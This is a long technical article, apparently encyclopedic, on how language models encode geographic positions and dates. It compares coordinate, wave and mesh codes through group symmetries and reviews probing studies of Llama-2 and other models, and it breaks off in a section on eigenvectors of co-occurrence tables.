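# Geographic and spatial representations in language models and the symmetries of space

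## Symmetries of space and two ways to encode a position

Geographic and spatial representations in language models are patterns in a model's internal numbers from which a researcher can work out positions, such as the latitude of a city, the place of a month in the year, or the side of a room where someone left a chair. In a much-cited example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) extracted a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models trained on text, by applying one linear formula to its internal state.

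Researchers disagree about what produces such a map. Some think that the model stores something close to coordinates. Others think that the stored numbers rise and fall in waves across the map, because how often writers mention two places together depends mostly on how far apart they are. Still others think that the model stores only associations, above all which country a place is in, and that the geometry comes from the researcher's formula. Much of the argument depends on symmetry, a word used in this field in at least three senses. Writing the codes out in full, with a few numbers, resolves some of the disagreement without an experiment.

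### From a place name to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, so *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) writes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each part of a layer as reading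 from it and writing to it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

A name like "New York" covers more than one token. Attention carries information forward, so the last token of the name is the natural place to look for facts about the whole. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 names of places around the world through the models and saved the activation on the last token at every layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. That gives a table A with one row per place. Beside it they set a table Y with the true latitude and longitude of each place, and looked for the weights W that make

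‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly, because a formula with thousands of free weights can otherwise memorise its examples. A formula of this kind is a linear probe: it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results.

The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the variance in the true values that its predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average latitude scores 0. On places left out of the fitting, a bad probe can score below 0. A high R² shows that a weighted sum can recover the information, but it does not show that the model itself uses the information that way, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn, and it leaves open how much of the geometry came from Y.

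Principal components and static word embeddings also recur in this report. The principal components of a set of vectors are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the vectors' variance each accounts for. Researchers usually examine the shape of a set of activations by plotting it on the top two or three components. Static word embedding methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, are much simpler than language models. They learn one vector per word, so "Paris" has the same vector whether the text is about France or Texas. They learn these vectors entirely from co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often two words appear near each other compared with chance.

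The comparison with chance matters, since people write about Paris far more than about Brest. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the quantity

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which i and j appear together. If two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, M is 0; if they meet twice as often, it is 2/3. Embedding methods of this family learn vectors whose inner products come close to reproducing M, provided that the vectors have enough components. (The inner product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them component by component and adding up.) The table of all inner products in a set of vectors is its Gram matrix, so for static embeddings the Gram matrix is roughly a copy of the co-occurrence table. When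 the entry for two places depends only on the distance between them, the function that takes the distance and returns the entry is called the kernel.

### Shifts, turns and groups

A group, in mathematics, is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse. (Combining must also be associative, which it always is for transformations.) For example, the shifts of dates along a timeline form a group. Shifting every date forward by ten years and then by five is the same as shifting by fifteen, a shift of zero changes nothing, and a shift of minus ten undoes a shift of ten. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) starts with the four quarter-turns of a square, where two turns of 90° make one of 180°.

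A group by itself specifies only how its members combine. An action specifies what each member does to a particular kind of object, and one group can act on many kinds. For example, calendar shifts act on months, and the one-month shift takes January to February and December back to January. These shifts may also act on a model's vectors for the months, if some regular operation turns each month's vector into the next month's.

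The symmetries of the plane include rotations as well as shifts, and the order in which they are applied matters. A point that starts at the origin, moves 10 units east and then makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the origin ends up 10 units north. If the rotation comes first, the point ends up 10 units east. A sphere has only rotations. Going 10 degrees east on the globe is a rotation about the polar axis, and it covers about 1,110 kilometres on the equator but only about 730 at the latitude of Paris. Order generally matters for rotations of a sphere about different axes too. If a point starts where the Greenwich meridian crosses the equator, a quarter-turn east about the polar axis, followed by a quarter-turn about the axis through the starting point, can carry it to the North Pole. In the opposite order, the two rotations leave it on the equator at 90° east. Treating longitude and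 latitude as flat coordinates therefore works fairly well across a country or a continent but poorly for the whole Earth.

A function is invariant under a group if transforming the input does not change the output, so f(g·x) = f(x) for every member g. It is equivariant if the output changes in a matching way, that is, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein use the example of the Mona Lisa in four orientations. An invariant face recogniser gives the same name for all four, while a program that marks the tip of the nose should be equivariant, since the mark has to turn with the picture. On a flat map, the distance between two cities is invariant under shifts and turns, and their midpoint is equivariant under both. The direction from one city to the other stays the same when the map is shifted but turns when the map is turned.

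### The coordinate code

Let x be longitude and y latitude, both in degrees, and suppose that a model stores the place (x, y) as the vector

w(x, y) = c + x·u + y·v.

The vectors c, u and v are the same for every place. The vector c represents the point where both coordinates are zero, u is the change for each degree east, and v is the change for each degree north. This is a coordinate code, in which position varies along one straight direction per coordinate.

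In such a code, shifting a position by (a, b) adds a fixed vector: w(x + a, y + b) = w(x, y) + a·u + b·v. Moving any city 10 degrees east, for example, adds 10u.

In the simplest coordinate code, with c = 0, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), each city's stored vector is its longitude and latitude. Karkada and colleagues give the position of Paris as latitude 48.86, longitude 2.35, so its vector is (2.35, 48.86). Madrid, at about 40.42 north and 3.70 west, has the vector (−3.70, 40.42). Moving both cities 10 degrees east changes the vectors to (12.35, 48.86) and (6.30, 40.42). The difference between them is still (6.05, 8.44), so the distance stays at 10.38, but their inner product rises from about 1,966 to about 2,053.

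A shift therefore preserves distances but changes inner products. This matters because static embeddings learn inner products from the text, and a transformer's attention uses them to determine how much information one token takes from another.

Analysts often subtract the average vector of a set before computing inner products. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that this cancels any shift applied to the whole set. In a coordinate code, however, pairs near the edge of the map still have larger inner products than equally separated pairs near the middle. If positions are measured from the centre of the map, two towns at 1 and 2 degrees east have an inner product of 2, while two towns at 11 and 12 degrees east have an inner product of 132.

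Rotating the map about the origin by an angle θ moves a place one degree east of the origin to cos θ degrees east and sin θ degrees north. Its vector changes from c + u to c + cos θ·u + sin θ·v. If u and v are at right angles and equally long, this is an ordinary rotation in the plane they span, and it preserves all distances. If u instead has length 2 and v has length 1, a quarter-turn changes a one-degree step east, of length 2, into a one-degree step north, of length 1. A linear rule still carries the old vectors to the new ones, but it stretches some distances and shrinks others.

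A probe cannot detect this difference. Its weights can compensate for long, short or slanting directions, so with a constant term and no penalty on the weights, it fits equally well after any invertible linear change of the vectors. Yao and colleagues sort such changes into three nested groups. Affine changes (any invertible linear map followed by a shift) preserve straight lines and the rule that equal steps in position correspond to equal steps in the vectors. Similarities, which rotate, reflect and rescale, also preserve angles. Isometries preserve distances as well. The finding that a probe can read latitude holds after any affine change. This makes it robust but also rather weak, because it doesn't show whether the stored map has the right angles or proportions.

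For the same reason, the direction in which a probe reads longitude may differ from the direction in which the vector moves when longitude changes. If u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the place (x, y) gets the vector (x + y, y), and the weights that recover x are (1, −1), since (x + y) − y = x. These weights differ from u, so adding ten times the weights to a city's vector to move it 10 degrees east will shift the readout 20 degrees east and 10 degrees south. Yao and colleagues object to published analyses that treat the two kinds of vector as interchangeable without naming the geometry that would justify it.

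### The wave code

The alternative stores a position x as pairs of numbers (cos kx, sin kx), one for each of several frequencies k, with each pair scaled by its own amplitude. Each pair is a point on a circle. As x increases, the point moves around the circle, slowly for small k and quickly for large k.

Shifting x by Δ rotates each pair by the angle kΔ, which follows from the trigonometric addition formulas: cos k(x + Δ) = cos kΔ·cos kx − sin kΔ·sin kx, and similarly for the sine. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes this shift as a 2×2 matrix whose entries depend on Δ and k but not on x. The same matrix therefore works from every starting point, just as 10u does in the coordinate code.

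The months are the clearest example because the year repeats. On the slowest circle, one turn takes twelve months, so each month is a step of 30 degrees. If January is at (1, 0), February is at (0.87, 0.5). The same step takes June, at (−0.87, 0.5), to July, at (−1, 0). The next circle goes round twice a year, so each month is a step of 60 degrees and February is at (0.5, 0.87). Real embeddings come fairly close to these angles. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, computed month vectors from 17 million tokens of Wikipedia and found a median step of 31 degrees on the slowest circle and 66 on the second.

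The inner product of two positions on one circle is cos kx·cos kx′ + sin kx·sin kx′, which equals cos k(x − x′) and so depends only on their separation. On the slowest circle, January and February have an inner product of 0.87, and so do June and July. With several circles, the inner product is a sum of cosines, each weighted by the square of its amplitude, and that sum is a kernel in the sense above. Shifting every position by the same amount therefore leaves the Gram matrix of a wave code unchanged, which is never true of a coordinate code before centring. Because the cosine is the same for a positive and a negative separation, inner products alone cannot distinguish February from December as neighbours of January. To determine which position comes later, a model must use the cosine and sine pairs in some other way, for instance by rotating one of them first.

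In a wave code whose slowest circle goes once round the globe, moving Paris 10 degrees east turns the pair for its longitude on that circle from (0.999, 0.041) to (0.977, 0.214), a change of about (−0.02, 0.17). The same move changes the pair for a city at 90° east by about (−0.17, −0.02). Both pairs turn by 10 degrees, but the vectors added to them point in different directions. On a circle with k = 3, the same move is a turn of 30 degrees. The vector that encodes the position always keeps the same length, whereas in a coordinate code it gets longer as a place gets further from the code's zero point.

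In two dimensions, each wave has a direction as well as a wavelength. A shift still rotates every sine-cosine pair, by an angle that depends on how far the shift goes along the wave's direction. Rotating the map changes the directions of the waves but keeps their wavelengths, so a wave running east might become one running northeast. The code can handle these rotations only if it contains waves in every direction, with equal amplitudes for equal wavelengths. A kernel that depends only on distance would produce exactly this balance on an unbounded plane. On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines.

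The original transformer used waves of this sort to encode word order. Attention does not register the order of the tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines of each token's position to its vector, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000·2π. They chose this code because shifting a position by a fixed amount transforms its code linearly, which they guessed would make it easy to attend to a word a given number of places back. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), an overview of such codes, notes that the inner product of two position vectors also depends only on how far apart the positions are. Vaswani and colleagues found, though, that learned position vectors worked about as well. Since engineers built these waves into the model, it remains an empirical question whether models form waves of their own for geographic quantities such as the longitude of Paris.

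### Why "symmetry or coordinates" is a poor way to pose the choice

The coordinate code and the wave code are both equivariant, so evidence of symmetry is not in itself evidence for waves. The codes differ in which operations on their vectors correspond to shifts and turns of the plane. In the coordinate code, each shift corresponds to adding a·u + b·v, and each turn corresponds to a linear map, which is a rotation when u and v are orthogonal and of equal length.

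Work on word order in transformers has already made this point. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of position codes within a single scheme. In one, moving along the sentence rotates vectors. In the other, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which the paper writes as a matrix by giving every vector an extra component equal to 1. In both families, a move of n followed by a move of m equals a move of n + m, and attention scores can depend on offsets alone, although only the rotations preserve the lengths of vectors.

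Calling a representation "linear" does not distinguish a coordinate code from a wave code either. Yao and colleagues count circular features as compatible with linear representation, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace and an invertible linear map carries subspaces to subspaces. Over a short enough stretch, a wave code is also nearly a coordinate code. Near x = 0, with angles in radians, cos kx is almost 1 and sin kx is almost kx, so the pair is close to (1, 0) + x·(0, k), which has the form c + x·u. On a unit circle representing all 360 degrees of longitude, 10 degrees spans an arc of length 0.1745 and a straight chord of length 0.1743.

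A straight line can also fit a wave well over a longer stretch. If a region runs from x = −1 to x = 1 and a single wave, sin(πx/2), rises through half a cycle across it, a linear fit from the wave's value to x has an R² of 0.986. Position on a closed loop takes more waves to fit, because it is measured from a cut and the sines must add up to a straight ramp that drops back there. One sine gives an R² of 0.61, three give 0.83 and five give 0.89. Karkada and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a linear probe can read coordinates off a wave code, with an error that shrinks as the probe gets more of the waves. We should therefore expect a linear probe to reach a high R² with either code.

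A code made only of country labels, with one vector for every French place and another for every German place, is not equivariant under shifts in any sense. Paris and Brest share a vector in this code, but shifting both 10 degrees east moves Paris's point to Bavaria and Brest's to eastern France. The shared vector would have to become two different vectors, and no operation on vectors can do that. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could still build a decent map from such a code by weighting each country's label with the coordinates of that country's centre. Of the codes considered here, only this one would be undermined by finding symmetry in the vectors themselves.

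### Symmetry of the text, of the vectors and of the answers

We can test whether text is symmetric by counting how often words co-occur, without examining a model. Storan and colleagues give the condition as M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y) for all pairs of words and all members of the group. For example, January and February should co-occur as often, relative to chance, as June and July do. To test this invariance for the months, one replaces each entry with the average over all pairs with the same separation, then measures how well the averages reproduce the original table. In their Wikipedia sample the R² was 0.87, which is close to symmetric but not exactly so. For stars, the group is the set of all rotations of the sphere. Cities are harder to test because a shift may not take one city to another, as a calendar shift does with months. Moving Paris 10 degrees east, for instance, takes it to a part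 of Bavaria with no comparable city. The practical test for places on a map is therefore whether pairs at equal distances have roughly equal entries.

The stored vectors are symmetric if they are equivariant, meaning that each shift or turn g has a single operation T, the same for all places x, with w(g·x) = T·w(x). An experimenter could test this by finding the T that takes January to February and checking whether it also takes June to July. For static embeddings, one can prove that symmetry in the text leads to symmetry in the vectors, because the inner products of the vectors reproduce the table M. No such theorem exists for the activations of a large language model, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to them rests on observations of the models.

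How the model uses the vectors is a separate question. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) considers families of questions that are rewritings of one another. It calls the target invariant if every rewriting has the same correct answer, and equivariant if the rewriting changes the correct answer by a known rule. If a map is turned a quarter turn clockwise, the distance from Paris to Madrid should stay the same, while the direction should change from southwest to northwest. A model's answers respect the symmetry if they follow these rules.

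Even that does not show that the computation is symmetric. A model might have memorized from a travel guide that Madrid lies southwest of Paris and apply a rule for renaming compass points, without using a map. Conversely, a model might represent the months in a perfect circle but still count forward from January by listing their names. To test whether the model uses the geometry to answer, an experimenter has to change the activation for a city, either by adding 10u or by rotating its pairs by the angles that correspond to a 10-degree move, and check whether the model then answers as though the city were 10 degrees further east.

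## The view that models store coordinates

A thousand cities form 499,500 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. Memorising these separately would take up a lot of a model's capacity, but two numbers per city are enough to calculate them all. Similarly, one number per event is enough to work out the order of any two events and the time between them. Training pushes a model to predict as much text as it can with a fixed number of parameters, so it may well learn coordinates even though nobody supplies them. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar expectation from the fact that birth years, latitudes and longitudes fit naturally on a number line. If models generally represent concepts in small linear subspaces, a model that handles these properties well should contain something like that line.

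Before 2023, there was little evidence that models store coordinates. An earlier study by Liétard and colleagues, which Gurnee and Tegmark mention, found only limited geographic information in word embeddings and small language models. The largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, while the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion. The strong form of the claim, which later researchers defend or attack, is that models hold position and date as linear quantities. It starts with Gurnee and Tegmark's results on Llama-2.

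### Three maps and three timelines

Three of their six datasets concern time. For the world map, they took cities, natural features and buildings from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and kept those whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. For the longest timeline, they took up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade. They included the creator's name with each song, film and book because many titles are ambiguous. They put all works by one creator in either the fitting set or the test set, so a probe could not date a test song just by matching its singer to one in the fitting set.

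They fitted a separate probe at every layer. The ridge regression set out in the previous section has an exact solution,

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix, so each fit is a single calculation. To choose λ, they left out each training example in turn and checked how well the others predicted it. The table gives R² on names outside the fitting set, at 60% of the way through each model's layers. The last column is for a nonlinear probe.

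| Dataset | Target | Names | Llama-2 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | latitude, longitude | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | latitude, longitude | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | latitude, longitude | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
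| Songs, films, books | release date, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rise with model size on every dataset. For both dates and places, they also rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. This fits other researchers' finding that feed-forward parts in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about a name and add them to the vector on its last token. The letters of "Dante Alighieri" don't give his death year, 1321, so the model has to supply it. Scores are lowest for New York, probably because most of its entries are obscure schools, churches and bridges. The largest model also gains most over the smaller ones on this dataset.

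### The inference from probes to a linear code

A probe that takes weighted sums can detect a linear code, but it may also score fairly well on a curved one. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a second probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can transform the activations nonlinearly before predicting a position. If the model stored places along a curve, this probe should have done much better. Its largest gain in R² across all three models and six datasets was 0.02, and it often did worse on the New York and headlines datasets. They took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

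The more cautious wording is safer. A neural network of this kind can approximate a linear probe almost perfectly, so where it scores lower than the linear probe, it has overfitted its training examples. A shortage of data may also partly explain why it does no better elsewhere. As the previous section showed, a linear probe can also read a wave code well, so a flexible probe would have little to add even if the model used one.

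*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reported a different result for DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Nonlinear probes consistently outperformed linear ones, by a wider margin in GPT-Neo. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt instead of taking the last token of the name, and they scored these probes by distance over the globe. That measure puts a linear formula for latitude and longitude at a disadvantage, because places on either side of the 180° meridian can be close together but have very different longitudes. Model size may also matter, although within Llama-2 the nonlinear probe's advantage on world places hardly changed, from 0.016 in the 7B model to 0.015 in the 70B model.

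### Prompts, kinds of name and principal components

If a model stores a position for each place, that position should be present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Gurnee and Tegmark put several prompts before the names. Asking the 70B model for the latitude and longitude, or for the release date of a book, made almost no difference compared with the name alone. Writing names in capitals lowered the probe's scores, and so did putting ten random tokens before the name, by more than they had expected. For headlines, adding a full stop helped, and the probe did better on the full stop than on the last word. The model apparently gathers information about the sentence there.

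A second worry is that the model might keep unrelated latitude scales for cities and lakes, with the probe adding the two together. To test this, they fitted the probe without one kind of entity and then used it to predict locations or dates for that kind. They scored each prediction by the share of all predicted points that were closer to the true location or date than it was, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error for world places rose from 0.113 to 0.147 when the probe had never seen that kind of place. For historical figures, it stayed at 0.149. For entertainment, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the order of the predicted dates remained good, so the probe seems to have placed one kind of work too early or too late as a group. They also left out whole countries and centuries to test the objection that the probe only combines country labels.

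They also fitted the probe to only the first few principal components of the activations, so that it had fewer weights with which to memorise. With few components, the probe already put places and events in roughly the right order, but R² rose much more slowly as they added more. They take this to mean that the model represents space and time prominently enough to appear in the top dozen or so components, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert the model's own scale into degrees and years. The first several components mainly separated kinds of entity, such as cities from buildings, so the vectors differ more by kind of entity than by position.

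### Timelines outside Llama-2

The probes above learned from tens of thousands of dated names. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used only a handful of examples and trained no probe. They worked with commercial embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text. They built a time axis by subtracting the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and adding up the differences, then ranked every other text by its cosine similarity to that axis. For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the best model's ranking had a Kendall correlation above 0.8 with the true order. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A latitude axis built from two pairs of places gave 0.615, and a longitude axis gave 0.795. These results support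 the coordinate view better than a high R² does, because a simple difference between a few examples leaves little room for memorising.

The same study also has the clearest evidence against a single straight timeline. If models stored time as a coordinate, moving one year later would add the same vector in every period, so an axis built from one stretch of news should also order another. Using daily averages of news articles from 2020 to 2025, Feuerstein and colleagues found that an axis ordered the days between its seeds well but failed on days far outside them. They conclude that the axis follows the drift of topics within a period and is not a general direction for time. News embeddings are a hard case because an article's vector mostly reflects its subject. A single axis might order the death years of famous people better.

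Feuerstein and colleagues found a similar puzzle with longitude. They split the world's well-known cities into three arcs and built an axis for each. One arc ran from Tokyo east across the Pacific to Manhattan. A flat longitude scale jumps from 180 to −180 along this route, so it places Auckland on the far side of Tokyo from Manhattan, and Los Angeles beyond Manhattan. For Tokyo, Sydney, Auckland, Honolulu, Los Angeles, Chicago and Manhattan, the flat scale orders 12 of the 21 pairs correctly, a Kendall correlation of 0.14. The measured correlation for the whole arc was 0.848, the highest of the three, and the researchers suggest that the model may represent longitude as a loop. However, the input included each city's country, which would be enough to order many of the pairs without any information about longitude.

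Dates written in digits are another kind of timeline, since the model can read the year instead of recalling it. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, averaged a model's activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, in several date formats and five languages, and fitted a linear formula for the year. They then compared its R² with the models' accuracy on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. In languages with plenty of training text, such as English and German, this R² was the strongest predictor of accuracy. In Hausa, which has very little, a better predictor was whether the model's tokenizer broke dates into meaningless fragments. The link between a straight timeline and correct answers is only a correlation, and a better-trained model might have both for other reasons. Year numbers may also be unevenly spaced.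 *The Other Mind* (2025) finds that early layers place them on a logarithmic scale and that deeper layers measure them from a reference time.

### A mesh instead of two axes

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that Llama-2 represents space as a hierarchical mesh; they do not conclude that it stores a latitude and a longitude. The model would have reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods, and each point would have its own direction in the activations. The model would represent a place as a weighted combination of the nearest reference points at every scale. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, which would explain why the 70B model does so much better on New York.

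A linear probe can read longitude perfectly from a representation that is much weaker than a coordinate code. Suppose that reference points at 0, 8 and 16 degrees east have the vectors b₀, b₈ and b₁₆, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and that a town between two neighboring points is represented by a weighted average of their vectors. A town at 2 degrees east is then 0.75·b₀ + 0.25·b₈. A linear probe with the weights 8·b₈ + 16·b₁₆ gives its longitude as 2 and is equally exact for every other town between 0 and 16 degrees, so its R² is 1. But no single vector represents a move of one degree east. Moving east adds a multiple of b₈ − b₀ up to 8 degrees and a multiple of b₁₆ − b₈ after that, and these two directions are at an angle of 120 degrees. The vectors for 0 and 16 degrees are also no further apart than those for 0 and 8.

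Unlike country labels, which either apply to a place or don't, the weights in a mesh change gradually from one town to the next, so the model has information about where a place lies between its neighbours. But a linear probe can recover a map from either the mesh or the labels.

### Coordinates learned from local descriptions

Ordinary text about Paris mentions France, French and the Seine, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's map comes from such clues. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed these clues in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* by scattering 1,024 places over an imaginary grid of 100 by 100 kilometres and giving each an arbitrary identifier. They then further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another but no coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the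 model gave the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%.

To look for a map inside the model, they fitted a probe to the final-layer vectors of 90% of the places and tested it on the other 10%. The probe's R² rose from about zero before the extra training to close to 1 afterwards, with an average error of 1.18 kilometres. This probe was nonlinear, but a linear one also reached an R² of 0.97 for the east-west coordinate and 0.99 for the north-south one, with an average error of 4.99 kilometres. The map has no countries that could help a probe predict location, so the experiment is good evidence that a transformer can work out absolute positions from relative ones. It is weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text, which seldom states exact distances and bearings.

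They then trained the model on shortest routes through a road network on the same grid. It planned 83.63% of routes perfectly between pairs of places whose direct route was not in its training data. Probes could also track its position along the route, although here a linear probe did much worse than a nonlinear one, with an R² of about 0.68 against 0.99.

The model performed badly when Xia and colleagues changed a step in the middle of a route it had planned correctly. When they replaced the road with a different one, it chose a valid road for its next step only 11.85% of the time and finished on average 27 kilometres from the destination. When they reversed the direction of travel, it chose a valid road 43.61% of the time but finished 56 kilometres away. It recovered more often at junctions where many of the training routes turned. Xia and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge of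 the road network is fragmented.

A model with a good map can still recover poorly, however. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a model trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Other researchers had judged its street map incoherent because it went astray on detours, but Beckmann and colleagues found accurate representations of nearly all 4,516 intersections. The model went astray because these representations overlap. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model sometimes acted as if it were somewhere else. Forced detours put it in this situation, and it then made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Nobody has checked whether Xia and colleagues' model fails for the same reason.

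In a variation on the grid experiment, Xia and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on questions and answers, using a method that does not reward predicting the place names in the questions. This copy answered even more accurately, with an average distance error of 0.003%, but the probe's R² on the final-layer vectors of the place names was only about 0.5. The model therefore did not need a well-ordered map in those vectors to answer accurately, though it may have assembled the positions at a later token, which the probe did not cover.

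### Size, compression and instruction tuning on a map of France

Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, applied the linear probe to newer models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted it to 100 of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities and tested it on the other 900. Because all the municipalities are in France, a country label cannot help the probe tell them apart, although region labels could.

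Among models with parameters stored at 16 bits each, larger ones generally gave more precise positions, up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits (quantization), which lets a large model fit on one graphics card, made the probe less accurate in every case. The compressed 70- and 72-billion-parameter models did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made positions harder to read in the Llama models but made little difference in Qwen and most Mistral models. Decoupes and Guille point out that a linear probe cannot show whether the tuning erased geographic information or only made its arrangement nonlinear.

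They also disagree with Gurnee and Tegmark about prompts. A question such as "Where is the city of La Rochelle?" gave clearly better positions than the bare name, and a request for coordinates usually worked best. Part of the reason may be that they read only the last layer, where the model is about to predict the next word and a question has more influence on which information remains. Many French town names, such as Nancy and Tours, are also ambiguous on their own.

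When Decoupes and Guille asked for coordinates in words, the best model was off by 87 kilometres on average. Some Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign on western longitudes, which moved towns in Brittany to the mirror-image position east of Greenwich. A model that does this still has the town's distance from the meridian roughly right, so its written answer can be far off even when its geographic knowledge is fairly good.

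### What a high R² establishes

A high R² on unseen names shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover position or date. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, because a probe that had only memorised its training examples would fail on those names.

R² is less informative about precision. With an R² of 0.911, the typical error is about 30% of the spread of the true values, because √(1 − 0.911) ≈ 0.30. If the longitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error is 21 degrees, more than the width of France. For New York, where R² is 0.359, the typical error is 80% of the spread, only a little better than placing everything at the city's centre. For historical figures, where R² is 0.835, the typical error would be around 200 years if the dates had a standard deviation of 500 years. How much these errors matter depends on the use. *From Kepler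 to Newton* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.86 for the positions encoded in a transformer's token vectors and calls the resulting map too poor to support a world model.

A high R² also doesn't show how a model arranges places internally. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. A model trained on distances arranged the cities in threads, one trained on angles spread them over a surface, and one trained on compass directions broke them into clusters. A linear probe could read coordinates from most of these arrangements. Similarly, the Manhattan model's vectors reflect the layout of the streets, but Beckmann and colleagues needed 244 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation among its intersections, while a pure coordinate code would need two. Intersections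 with the same legal moves had more similar vectors than intersections that were merely close together. A decent score can even arise without anything like a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that in static embeddings, the similarity of a place's name to many ordinary words correlates with the place's coordinates.

There is some stronger evidence for coordinates, both from maps that appear before anyone fits a probe and from axes with the right geometry. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on random walks over a grid develops x and y axes at right angles in its late layers, whereas models trained to plan the shortest routes form no such map. When Park trained one model on all seven kinds of question, a recognisable map of the world appeared in its principal components, without any coordinates to guide the analysis. Models trained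 on two or three kinds of question also ended up with more similar arrangements than models trained on one, even when they had no kind of question in common. By contrast, the first principal components in Llama-2 mostly sort names by type, and position appears in later ones. This is somewhat unexpected, because ordinary text also raises many different questions about places and so might favour a map in the same way.

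## The view that text statistics impose translation symmetry

Karkada and colleagues start from the statistics of text, whereas the argument for coordinates starts from what would help a model predict text. They prove that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how many months lie between them, a word embedding method must arrange the months in circles, whether or not circles help prediction. Similar assumptions about years and places lead to curved timelines and rippled maps. The proof uses little beyond linear algebra, and a vocabulary of four words is enough to show how it works.

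### From counts to eigenvectors

The table M from the first section, which Karkada and colleagues write as M*, compares the co-occurrence of every pair of words with what chance predicts. All its entries lie between −2 and 2, and near zero they closely follow the logarithm of the ratio between actual and chance co-occurrence. For words that co-occur twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.667 and the logarithm is 0.693. Karkada and colleagues computed the table for the 25,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, which had about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They counted words within 16 words of each other as co-occurring and gave closer pairs more weight.

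An embedding method looks for vectors whose inner products reproduce M. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec comes close to minimising

‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where each row of W is the vector for one word. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list φ of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. If the vectors have d components, the best fit takes the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues and sets component μ of word i to

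W_iμ = √λ_μ · φ_μ(i).

If d is large enough to reproduce M exactly, the inner products among the months' vectors are the entries in the twelve-by-twelve block of M for the months. One can then work out how the months are arranged from that block and ignore the other 24,988 words.

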